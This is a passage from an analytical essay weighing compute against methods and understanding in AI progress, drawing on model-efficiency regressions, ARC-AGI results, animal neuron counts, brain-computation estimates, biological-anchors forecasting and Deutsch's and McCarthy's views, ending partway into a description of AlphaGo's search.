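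In his review for Epoch AI, Ho found estimates ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His own guess was 10-fold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. He pointed out that 10-fold a year implies a million-fold gain over the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, whose algorithms aren't very different. He thought much of the gain came from better training text, including text written by other models, and some from designs whose advantage grows with compute.

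### Bigger models at the top, better methods below

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, asked whether the leading companies are ahead because of secret methods or because they have more compute. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Their regression predicts the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), where *s* is the score after a correction for guessing:

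*log-odds = constant + 0.79 × log10(compute) + period + developer + remainder*

The period term measures progress that all developers share, and the developer term measures how much better one company's models are than their compute and date predict. The remainder covers what is specific to a single model. Ten times more compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 2.2 and would raise a score of 30 percent to about 49 percent.

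Shared progress between the first period (late 2022 to autumn 2023) and the last (mid-2024 to early 2025) added 0.69, equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute, since 10^(0.69/0.79) is about 7.5. This is about 3.5-fold a year, measured between the midpoints of the two periods, which is close to the older historical estimate. But the middle period's figure was already 0.70, so the regression shows no shared progress after mid-2024. This may be partly noise, and the formula counts each company's private improvements separately.

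Mertens and colleagues found that Microsoft's models used compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, while DeepSeek's were only 2.3 times as efficient as the small developers'. Even within one company and period, models near the top of the efficiency range got 41 times as much from their compute as models near the bottom.

At the frontier, though, compute outweighed all of this, and the researchers attributed 80 to 90 percent of performance to it. The best model of the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best of the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which by their figures had about 5,000 times as much training compute. The left-hand column below breaks down the improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. The right-hand column compares an early model with a later, much smaller one that scored about the same.

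| Change in log-odds | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Particular model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

The first column depends on an uncertain estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute. OpenAI hasn't published the figure, so the researchers used an outside estimate of 10^27.6 FLOP. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* says that GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, says that each GPT model had been about 100 times larger than the one before, and that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue the trend. Together, these figures put GPT-4 near 10^25 FLOP and GPT-4.5 near 10^26, about a fortieth of the estimate used in the regression.

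With the lower figure, compute grew about 130-fold instead of 5,000-fold, and its contribution falls from 2.9 to 1.7, or two-thirds of the total. The −1.3 in the table, which makes GPT-4.5 look unusually inefficient, also almost disappears. An overestimate of the model's compute would produce such a penalty. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without any models whose compute figures came from this source, and compute was still the largest contributor to frontier progress. The finding that compute contributed most therefore seems more reliable than the estimate that it contributed 80 to 90 percent.

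Compute can also grow without better hardware. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute a dollar buys rises about 1.5-fold a year, while spending on compute has grown 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, better chips would have only about doubled compute in the 19 months between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5. The rest of the increase came from buying more chips or running them for longer.

Below the frontier, methods mattered far more. In January 2023, it took about 10^23.1 FLOP to score 15 percent on MMLU-Pro. By the end of the period covered by the data, Nvidia's Minitron 4B scored slightly higher with 10^21.4 FLOP, a 50-fold reduction. Including small developers raises the reduction to nearly 8,000-fold. However, Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a 15-billion-weight model and retraining the remainder on 94 billion tokens. By the 6*ND* rule, this retraining alone took 10^21.4 FLOP, so the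 figure excludes the compute used to train the larger model. Training on text written by other models causes a similar undercount, which may explain part of Microsoft's 60-fold advantage, since its small Phi models learned largely from such text.

The regression can't test the hardware claim, because all 809 models are language models trained with a method that already worked. Compute could explain most of the differences between them even if it would produce nothing without such a method. The regression does show that a developer who had the standard method and wanted to lead the field in 2024 mostly needed more compute.

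The data end in March 2025, and the researchers left out ten reasoning models. Their compute formula counts only the network's size and the amount of training text, so it misses the compute used for the trial and error of reinforcement learning and for answering prompts. When they added the ten models back, frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale was still the largest factor. Some of that drop may come from compute that the formula doesn't count.

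### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Two OpenAI models released about six months apart show what the formula leaves out. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was a much larger version of an established kind of model. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* tested whether its extra compute had worked as expected by fitting a line through eight Llama 3 models, which Meta had released within eight months and which ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion weights. GPT-4.5 was on or above the line.

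GPT-4.5 was still a disappointment in some respects. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI thought the model was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and regarded this as a disaster. On the common scale of Ho and colleagues, which covers many subjects, GPT-4.5 was slightly ahead, by 2.09 to 1.97. A company can therefore get the general improvement expected from scaling and still fall behind a competitor at the task its customers pay for.

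New models usually take more compute to train than their predecessors, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less than GPT-4.5, although the exact numbers are uncertain. OpenAI focused on post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text, and applied it to a smaller network. On the common scale, GPT-5 at its "high" setting reached 2.65, 0.56 above GPT-4.5, which is about as much as the frontier normally gained in a year.

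Based on the average effect of compute in the Llama families, a gain of 0.56 would require about 28 times more training compute if the method stayed the same. Estimates from the individual families range from 16 to about 100 times. OpenAI got the gain with less training compute, which is strong evidence that more training compute isn't the only way to get a better model. Applied to this pair, the Mertens regression would have to attribute more than the whole improvement to the method.

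However, the "high" setting lets GPT-5 write out its reasoning at length before it answers, so it uses more inference compute per question than a model that answers immediately. The comparison shows that OpenAI needed less training compute, but not that it needed less compute overall to get the same answers.

A cleaner comparison holds training compute roughly constant. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 and scored far better on MMLU, an easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro. A comparison across OpenAI's non-reasoning models suggests that the compute needed for a given MMLU score fell by a factor of 2 to 5 each year. If GPT-3 had been limited only by compute and not by its method, a model trained with the same compute five years later should have done no better.

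### Why reasoning models don't isolate either factor

To make a reasoning model, a company starts with a network that can already predict text and gives it problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics or programming problems. The model writes out its working, and training makes the kinds of working that led to correct answers more likely. Over many attempts, the model gets better at breaking a problem into steps, finding mistakes and trying another approach, which makes longer answers worth the extra computing they require.

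Extra computing power at inference helps much less without a method for using it. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) tested a small ordinary model with 1.5 billion weights on 100 school mathematics problems. The model got 58 right when it answered each problem once. Taking the most common of four answers to each problem used about four times the compute and got 62 right, a difference small enough to be chance. At least one of the four answers was correct on 79 problems, so the extra compute had produced many more right answers, but the vote often failed to select them.

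Reasoning training improves both a model's attempts and its ability to judge them. OpenAI had enough chips to let GPT-4 write long answers in 2023, but doing so didn't turn it into a reasoning model. The new method takes a lot of compute, for the large network it starts from, a great many practice attempts, and the long answers afterwards. Software and hardware both deserve credit, because the method made additional compute more useful, as the newer SAT solvers had.

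According to Ho and colleagues, every model that advanced the frontier between October 2024 and their study was a reasoning model. They also found that the rate of frontier progress had nearly doubled, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. But the best-fitting date for the change was April 2024, several months before the first reasoning model came out, so either something else contributed to the speedup or their method isn't precise enough to date it to within a few months.

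### The ARC-AGI puzzles

ARC-AGI, which the AI researcher François Chollet designed in 2019, is the clearest example of a test on which larger models did badly. Each puzzle in the first version shows a few small grids of coloured squares before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule, such as filling every enclosed shape with yellow, and apply it to a new grid. The rules vary from puzzle to puzzle, so remembering a huge amount of text helps less than it does on an exam.

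According to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles in 2020 and GPT-4o solved 5 percent in 2024, despite huge growth in training runs. In December 2024 the foundation reported that an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which had also trained on the public practice puzzles, scored 75.7 percent. With 172 times as much compute per puzzle, it scored 87.5 percent. The extra compute roughly halved the failures, at a very high price, while four years of larger models without the new method had raised the score by only 5 percentage points. The foundation's *Claude Opus 5* reports that the model had reached 97.5 percent by July 2026.

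ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small interactive games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. People could solve all of the games. The best frontier model scored 0.5 percent at launch, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 percent and Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2 percent.

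A rise this fast is hard to explain by larger training runs alone. If they grow fourfold a year, they less than double in four months. Reinforcement learning and longer answers may have used far more compute than before, but companies rarely publish those figures. Opus 5 may also have practiced on games similar to those in ARC-AGI-3. Kaliaperumal points out that it was in a statistical tie with Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Anthropic's own Claude Fable 5 on Witness, an independent set of puzzles that the models had not trained on. One would expect such a result if part of Opus 5's gain on ARC-AGI-3 came from practice.

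In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the ordinary software around a model that manages its memory, tools and attempts. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness the foundation uses to compare companies, and 99.9 percent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view.

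The network was the same in both tests, so the 37-point difference can't come from training compute, but it could come partly from inference compute. A harness that keeps a short, accurate record of earlier moves may reduce computation, because the model doesn't have to reread everything. It may also let the model continue for many more moves, which would increase computation. The scores alone don't show which happened, so crediting the whole difference to better software would require comparing how many tokens Astra processed in each test.

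## What brains show about size and organisation

Animals offer another way to compare hardware with organisation, because their brains range from a few hundred neurons to hundreds of billions. But as with the record of released AI models, it is hard to tell which difference matters, because an elephant and a crow differ in senses, lifespan and upbringing as well as in brain size and layout. It is also hard to find a test that is fair to both. *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains* rejects the idea that large-brained primates are uniformly "more intelligent" than other mammals.

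Hardware and software are also harder to separate in a brain than in a computer. A computer loads a new program without changing its processors, but a brain learns by changing the strength of its own connections.

### Three rankings of the same animals

*The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports the number of neurons in the brain of one African elephant. The table compares the elephant with three primates.

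| | Brain mass | All neurons | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Human | 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 16.3 billion |
| Gorilla | 0.5 kg | about 30 billion | 8.9 billion |
| Rhesus macaque | 0.09 kg | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion |

An elephant's brain is heavier than a human's and has more neurons in total, but humans have more neurons in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that mammals use for perception and planning. About 97.5 percent of the elephant's neurons are in its cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. The elephant may need so many there to control its trunk or to process very low sounds. Its cortex has twice the mass of a human one but a third of the neurons, because each neuron, including its branches, is far larger.

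The number of cortical neurons seems the best of the three measures, but choosing it involves some hindsight. Herculano-Houzel had earlier proposed counting the neurons of the cortex and cerebellum together, and by that count elephants have three times as many as humans. Another popular measure divides an animal's brain mass by the mass expected for its body size. It ranks humans first, but it also ranks capuchin monkeys above great apes, even though the apes behave more flexibly.

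*The human advantage* (Herculano-Houzel, 2016) claims that humans have more cortical neurons than any other species, but long-finned pilot whales may be an exception. Researchers who sampled their cortex in 2014 estimated that it has about 37 billion neurons. Different counting methods complicate the comparison, but the highest of three human averages in *The uniqueness of the human brain* is only 21 billion.

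The number of neurons in the human brain is also less certain than the often-repeated figure of 86 billion suggests. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced that figure to a study of four men's brains, whose data are consistent with an average of 73 to 99 billion. Data from a later study of five women's brains are consistent with an average of 61 to 73 billion. Among those five, the second-lightest brain had the most neurons. Still, even 61 billion is about twice the gorilla's total.

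### Birds, and differences between people

Birds do surprisingly well with small brains. *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues, 2016) examined 28 species and found that parrots and songbirds have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. According to Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to the term ‘bird brain’* (2016), a macaw has more neurons in its forebrain than a macaque, even though the macaw's brain is about the size of a walnut and the macaque's is about the size of a lemon. Flight probably favoured light brains with small, tightly packed neurons.

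Neuron counts therefore explain only part of the puzzle. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens do about as well as great apes on a range of tests. Ravens are songbirds, and the highest neuron count in any songbird studied is 2.17 billion, according to *Bird Brains Have Numerous Neurons* (Lewis, 2016). A gorilla has four times that many in its cortex alone. Either the tests miss much of what apes can do, or ravens do more with each neuron.

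Bird brains also have a different layout. *NSF Workshop Report* describes the region that birds use for complex behaviour as clusters of neurons, while the mammalian cortex has layers, although their circuits have a lot in common. The two lineages separated about 300 million years ago, so evolution seems to have produced fairly similar abilities twice. Moravec took such cases, along with the octopus, as a sign that intelligence is easier to build than people assume. That is a reasonable conclusion about problem-solving at the level of a crow, but the evidence is weaker for general intelligence, which only one lineage has reached. Because only members of that lineage can ask the question, we would see one success even if general intelligence were very unlikely to evolve.

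Size still seems to matter among animals with the same general brain layout. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* reports that bird species with more forebrain neurons find more new ways of getting food. The relationship is weak among people. Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 studies in 2015 and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence test scores, which means volume accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in scores. Someone whose brain is larger than five-sixths of other people's would on average score about 3.6 points above the mean on an IQ test. The correlation doesn't establish that volume raises scores, since good childhood nutrition, for example, could increase both.

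### The human brain as a bigger primate brain

The strongest version of the hardware reading starts from how the number of neurons increases with brain size in primates. In most mammals, species with bigger brains also have bigger neurons, so extra tissue adds relatively few cells. This effect is much weaker in primates. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* reports that a springbok's cortex weighs 63 grams and an owl monkey's 11 grams, but the monkey's has slightly more neurons. A gorilla's cortex has about the same mass as a giraffe's but five times as many neurons.

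According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, the human brain follows the same scaling rules as other primate brains. It has about the mass expected for its number of neurons, and the usual proportion of them are in the cortex. It stands out only for its total number of neurons. If so, evolution may have produced human intelligence largely by building more of what monkeys already had.

The main anatomical objection concerns the prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead important for planning. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* reports that it makes up nearly 30 percent of the cortex in humans, 17 percent in chimpanzees and about 10 percent in small monkeys, which looks like reorganisation. But Mariana Gabi and colleagues, whose work appears in Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (2016), counted neurons instead of measuring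 area and found no relative expansion in humans. Neither result shows much about how the neurons are connected, and those connections could have changed while the proportions stayed the same.

Some people extend the hardware view to machines by estimating how much computation a brain does while it learns. They multiply the number of connections by how many times a second each can act, and by the number of seconds the brain takes to mature. By this method, a honeybee with a billion connections, each acting up to 100 times a second for a million seconds, does about 10^17 operations. A raven does about 2 × 10^22, and estimates for humans are around 10^24 or 10^25. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which would put it between the raven and the human.

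That order looks plausible, but the calculation allows many different assumptions. Real connections may act about once a second on average, so using the average instead of the maximum would cut the animals' figures a hundredfold. Elephants and pilot whales also need special explanations, such as that most neurons in the cerebellum have few connections, or that there is less to learn in the open ocean. These may be correct, but they are about organisation and experience rather than computing power. Among machines, GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 although it very likely used less training compute, which the ranking can't explain.

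### Does the small genetic difference point to a single idea?

Deutsch drew the opposite conclusion from the comparison with apes. In an abridged essay published by the Oxford Martin School (2012), he argued that humans have general intelligence and apes don't, so the information needed for it must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He therefore thought it plausible that programmers are "just a single idea" away from programming general intelligence, though it would have to be one of the best ideas ever.

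Kurzweil's estimate that the human genome is far too small to describe the brain's connections gives some support to Deutsch's view. If the estimate is right, whatever separates a newborn human from a newborn chimpanzee must be fairly compact, such as a rule for growth or learning.

The small genetic difference fits a hardware explanation at least as well as it fits a new program, because the instructions for growing more neurons can also be compact. Neurons come from progenitor cells that first multiply by dividing in two, so each extra round of division doubles their number. Going from a gorilla's 30 billion neurons to a human's 86 billion would take fewer than two extra rounds. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* suggests that small changes in gene regulation could have extended this period of growth. In brain tissue grown in the laboratory, one phase of the progenitors'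 division cycle lasts about 17.5 hours in humans and 12.8 in chimpanzees.

A second problem is that the genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees shows only how much evolution had to add to an ape. If a programmer fixes a navigation system by changing one line out of ten million, someone who has only that line still can't build the system. Chimpanzees already have vision, memory, motor control and some ability to learn from others, and Deutsch's argument includes no estimate of how hard those would be to program. The difference also isn't tiny in absolute terms. The two genomes differ at about 35 million single letters, and although most of these probably do nothing, the rest could encode many ideas.

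Deutsch would reply that apes don't have a weaker form of human understanding. He cites Richard Byrne's research on gorillas, which he takes to show that apes copy useful behaviour without knowing what it is for. If he is right, a bigger brain would only make an ape better at copying. Neuron counts can't rule this out, because humans are the only species with both human understanding and that many neurons in a primate brain.

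Extra computing power alone also seems a poor explanation for how much more humans can do than gorillas. A human brain has about three times as many neurons as a gorilla's and takes longer to mature, so it might do ten times as much calculation while learning. Among the Llama models, ten times more compute raised capability by roughly as much as the best models gained in eight or nine months. The analogy between brains and models is loose, but a gain of that size seems too small to explain the difference between using a stick and building a rocket.

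### Culture as software

Culture could supply much of the rest. Moravec thought that modern humans were perhaps the species most affected by learning passed between individuals, rather than the most individually intelligent animals. A child who learns to count, read and do algebra gets methods that other people took thousands of years to invent. These methods are like software, because they change what the brain can do without making it bigger.

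People 50,000 years ago had brains at least as large as ours, but none of them could do long division. Their descendants can, after a few years of school. This is close to a swap experiment, because the software improved enormously while the hardware stayed about the same.

Psychologists have also tried giving an ape human software, in the form of a human upbringing. In 1931 Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in an infant chimpanzee called Gua and raised her with their baby son for nine months. She learned to respond to dozens of spoken requests but never spoke. Since chimpanzees are badly equipped for speech, later researchers taught apes to use signs. The apes learned many signs but seldom combined them into anything like a sentence. So a human upbringing isn't enough for human language without a human brain, although these experiments don't show whether the ape lacks neurons or the right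 organisation.

Culture explains why a small biological change could have had huge consequences, because once a species can copy methods accurately enough, each generation starts with more of them than the last. Culture also weakens Deutsch's inference, since some of what he calls general intelligence may have accumulated outside the genome.

### Moravec's millionfold gap

Moravec based his estimate of a millionfold gap between 1970s computers and the brain on vision, where he could compare nerve tissue with programs he had written himself.

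The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated the eye as sending pictures of a million points each, about ten times a second. The first layers of nerve cells do simple operations on the whole picture, such as subtracting the average brightness around each point to bring out edges. He estimated that the visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer needed for one such operation. The visual system would then do

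*1,000 operations × 10 pictures = 10,000 whole-picture operations a second*

His laboratory's computer, a PDP-10, needed at least 160 seconds for one. Multiplying 10,000 by 160 gives a shortfall of a factor of 1.6 million. He acknowledged that a clever program could skip many of the operations, which might reduce the shortfall tenfold.

As a check, he assumed 40 billion neurons that could each switch on or off a thousand times a second, and again found a roughly millionfold gap. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because neurons in the cortex probably fire only about once a second on average, which would shrink the gap about a thousandfold. He also left out that each neuron combines signals from thousands of others, which would widen the gap again.

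He later based his estimate on the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he calculated that the retina makes a million detections of edges or motion ten times a second. At 100 computer instructions per detection, matching it would take 10^9 instructions a second. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so he arrived at 10^14 for the whole brain. Scaling by the number of neurons instead, using his own figures of 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, would have given 10^12.

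In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) says his estimate rose from 10^12 operations a second in the 1970s to 10^13 in the 1980s and 10^14 in the 1990s. A supercomputer reached 10^12 in 1996, and today's phones can exceed that. Neither thinks like a person, and the two possible explanations are the same as for Turing's storage estimate.

Moravec thought that chess supported his later estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue's chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running 3 × 10^12 instructions a second, a thirtieth of that estimate. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But hippke's experiments suggest that a modern program on an ordinary 1997 PC would have played as well as Kasparov. Deep Blue's speed therefore mostly reflects how much calculation its program needed, and can't be used to estimate the computing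 power of Kasparov's brain.

### Carlsmith's range and present machines

The most thorough attempt since then is by Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, who consulted more than 30 experts. His main method estimates what it would take to imitate the brain's mechanisms closely enough to do the same tasks. It can be reduced to a multiplication:

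*connections × signals per second × FLOP per signal*

The human brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 connections, each carrying 0.1 to 1 signal a second. If calculating a signal's effect takes 1 to 100 FLOP, reproducing this signalling would take between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP per second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough to match the brain, and saw less than a 10 percent chance that it would take more than 10^21.

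The upper limit comes partly from physics. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature uses at least 3 × 10^−21 joules. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can't erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If each useful FLOP corresponds to at least one erased bit, matching the brain needs no more than about 7 × 10^21 FLOP per second. Carlsmith didn't consider the argument conclusive, because the step from bits to FLOP is an assumption.

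These amounts of calculation would probably be enough, but a program might need less. Some of the experts also doubted the whole approach.

Nvidia's B200, a chip widely used for AI, does about 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second at the precision common in training, twice Carlsmith's central figure for the brain. The data centre that the AI company xAI opened in Memphis in 2024 started with 100,000 older chips that each did about 10^15, for a total of about 10^20. That equals 100,000 brains at the central figure, or 1,000 if a brain does 10^17.

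A single B200 chip can match the estimate of the brain's arithmetic but not its memory. Carlsmith assumed that a computer would have enough memory and could move data quickly enough. Moravec allowed one byte for each of the brain's 10^14 connections, or 100 terabytes. A B200 holds about 0.19 terabytes, so storing that much would take more than 500 chips. Even if one chip could hold it all, reading all the data once would take about 12 seconds at the chip's top speed. A large data centre can match both the arithmetic and memory estimates many times over.

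This supports half of the programming claim, that hardware is adequate, at least for running a human-level program that works roughly as the brain does. It doesn't show the same for making one. Carlsmith notes that the image-recognition network ResNet-152 used about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but about 10^19 to train, a billion times more.

Carlsmith's central estimate also lets us compare a lifetime of brain activity with the training of an AI model. At that rate, a person's brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years. Training GPT-4 took about ten times that, by the figures cited earlier, yet its successor GPT-4o solved only 5 percent of the first ARC-AGI puzzles, despite having seen far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Perhaps 10^24 is too low, or perhaps people learn more efficiently because evolution had already produced a good learning method.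 In either case, matching this estimate of a lifetime's computation wasn't enough to produce general intelligence with the software of the time.

### A worm that nobody can fully simulate

No simulation yet reproduces all the behaviour of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, though computers are almost certainly powerful enough to run one. The worm is a millimetre long and has 302 neurons with roughly 7,000 connections. John White and colleagues published its wiring diagram in 1986, after years of tracing cells through thousands of thin slices. If each connection acted 100 times a second and each action took 100 FLOP to calculate, simulating the whole nervous system would need about 7 × 10^7 FLOP per second, far less than a phone can do.

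Much of the difficulty is that the diagram doesn't show what the connections do. It may show that neuron A connects to neuron B, but not how strongly, or whether A makes B more or less active. To measure these effects, Francesco Randi and colleagues activated the worm's neurons one at a time with light in 2023 and recorded how the others responded. The responses often differed from what the wiring predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they aren't connected to.

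Simulations have improved. At the end of 2024 a group in Beijing published BAAIWorm, which combines detailed models of 136 neurons with a simulated body and surroundings. It moves in a zigzag towards food, as a real worm does, but real worms also mate, lay eggs and learn to avoid the smell of bacteria that made them ill. Also in 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a simple model of a much larger brain, the fruit fly's, with over 100,000 neurons. They based it on the wiring and the likely effect of each neuron on its neighbours, and it correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming. Wiring therefore seems more informative in some animals, or for some behaviours, than the worm alone would suggest.

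Moravec's and Kurzweil's plans to copy a human brain face a serious problem, because researchers still lack good models of single neurons even for the worm. The failure to simulate the worm is weaker evidence against other ways of building intelligence, since an engineer could program a small robot to crawl towards food without knowing anything about worms. The failure also partly reflects limited effort, as much of the work has come from small groups and from OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011.

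### Can brain estimates be turned into dates?

Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used his estimate in a 2020 draft report that became known as "biological anchors". In it, she forecast when a company could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated the compute this would take with 2020 methods, then assumed that better software would halve it every two or three years. She combined that with forecasts of cheaper chips and larger budgets to get a probability for each year.

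The anchors are different estimates of the compute needed. The lowest, about 10^24 FLOP, is based on the computation a brain does in one human lifetime. The highest, about 10^41 FLOP, is based on all the computation nervous systems have done since they first evolved. The middle estimates are for training a network about as large as the brain, and are based on how much more data AI models need as they get larger. Cotra gave these most of the weight, and her median date was about 2052. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

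Yudkowsky attacked the method in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that brains and AI programs use computation so differently that we can infer almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other uses. A brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Computers have had that much power for decades, and what they can do with it depends on the program. He also expected new methods to change the computation required by amounts that could not be extrapolated from a smooth trend, so a forecaster would have to know the future software to predict the date.

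The comparison with watts works well against Moravec's early forecasts, but less well against Cotra's. She didn't assume that a machine with a brain's computing power would be intelligent. Training is a known way to turn compute into software, and its results had already improved fairly predictably with scale. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the foundation that had commissioned the report, replied similarly. He valued the anchors mainly as rough limits on when transformative AI was likely, and said they could serve that purpose without identifying a particular year.

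Yudkowsky's objection still applies to the software term. Cotra assumed that the compute needed would halve every two or three years, while the later historical estimate for language models was about every eight months. Over ten years, Cotra's rate reduces the compute needed by a factor of 10 to 32, and the later estimate reduces it by a factor of about 30,000. The difference largely disappears if the slower estimate of progress is right, as Whitfill's criticism suggests it could be.

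The choice of anchor matters even more, because the lowest and highest differ by a factor of 10^17. If physical compute grew fourfold a year and software threefold, getting from the lowest to the highest would take about 16 years. By then the largest training run would use four billion times as much physical compute as at the start. No plausible budget or electricity supply could support that, so if the highest anchor were right, nearly all the remaining gain would have to come from software.

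## Whether building intelligence has required understanding it

People who hold the understanding claim think that companies can't get software gains on that scale by adjusting existing programs, because nobody can write a generally intelligent program until somebody has explained what general intelligence is.

### Deutsch's case for theory first

In the 2012 essay published by the Oxford Martin School, Deutsch wrote that the field of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had "made no progress whatever" in six decades, and that nobody was any better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been. He had no doubt that an AGI was possible, since a universal computer with enough time and memory can imitate any physical object, including a brain. He attributed the lack of progress to philosophical mistakes about how minds acquire knowledge.

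Deutsch takes his own account from the philosopher Karl Popper, who denied that anybody extracts theories from observations. People notice a problem, guess at an explanation and then look for faults in the guess, which Deutsch calls conjecture and criticism. Astronomers could not have found the curvature of space-time just by recording more positions of the planets. Einstein had to guess it first, and the recorded positions then helped to show that his guess was better than Newton's.

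Deutsch thinks that children learn their first language this way too. In a 2025 podcast interview, Sana's *David Deutsch*, he said that a child guesses what other people mean, using their behaviour as clues, so we all end up with slightly different versions of our native language. If he is right, a program that turns experiences and rewards into ideas rests on a false theory of learning. In 2012 he compared work on such programs to treating infections by balancing the bodily humours. But the best models that companies train could fairly be described as programs of this kind, which is a problem for his view.

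The success of those models hasn't changed his mind. He told Sana that they let him write about twice as fast and that he hopes they will go further, but in a direction that is "almost the opposite" of AGI. He considers adding 357 to 753 in his head mindless, because the objective is fixed in advance. A gardener, by contrast, has no fixed idea of the garden and keeps guessing what it should be while working on it. The Decoder quotes him as saying that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations".

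When his interviewers asked what a sign of progress would look like, Deutsch said he would look for a book or paper rather than a machine. It would explain what general intelligence is, so that people could then write a program with that property.

McCarthy (1978), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a draft for an encyclopedia, gave the field's ultimate goal as understanding intelligence well enough to make computers more intelligent than people. He also wanted the knowledge to be visible inside the program. According to a memoir from the National Academy of Sciences (2024), he had an early idea for a "brain automaton" that would interact with a second automaton representing its surroundings. John von Neumann encouraged him to write it up, but McCarthy was dissatisfied because the automaton's internal structure wouldn't explicitly represent what people know, even if it acted intelligently. Today's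 neural networks don't explicitly represent human knowledge either.

### What would count as understanding

People use "understanding" for at least four things. An engineer may know how to build a system, be able to predict how well it will perform, be able to explain how it works inside, or have a general theory that covers every system of that kind. These can come apart. A brewer in 1700 could follow a recipe and predict roughly how strong the beer would be, but had no idea that yeast was alive, and certainly had no theory of metabolism. (The brewer did start with yeast that already existed, and could never have designed it.)

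The claim that building intelligence requires understanding it would be nearly empty if understanding meant only knowing how to build the system, because anyone who can build something reliably knows that. Deutsch requires a general theory. McCarthy chose a particular task and mostly asked for an explanation of the mechanisms it needs, which is easier to test.

### What Go required

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and each other's stones. A typical position may have 200 legal moves. Looking three moves ahead for each player then means examining 64 trillion positions, compared with about 1.8 billion in chess, so plain search is hopeless.

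In 2007 McCarthy wrote that Go programs were very bad players despite considerable work on them, and called this a "scandalous weakness". He thought they lacked a method people use, which is to divide a position into smaller ones, analyse each separately and then work out how they interact. People do this in chess too, but chess programs, unlike Go programs, could make up for lacking it with thousands or millions of times as much calculation.

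In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. It used two kinds of neural network: a policy network, which gave each legal move in a position a probability, and a value network, which estimated who would win from that position. The policy network first learned from about 30 million positions in strong players' games, until it could predict the human's move 57 percent of the time. A copy of it then improved by playing against itself.

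AlphaGo combined these with a tree search, which decides at each step which move to examine further. In a slightly simplified form, it picks the move with the highest value of

*Q + P × √T / (1 + N)*

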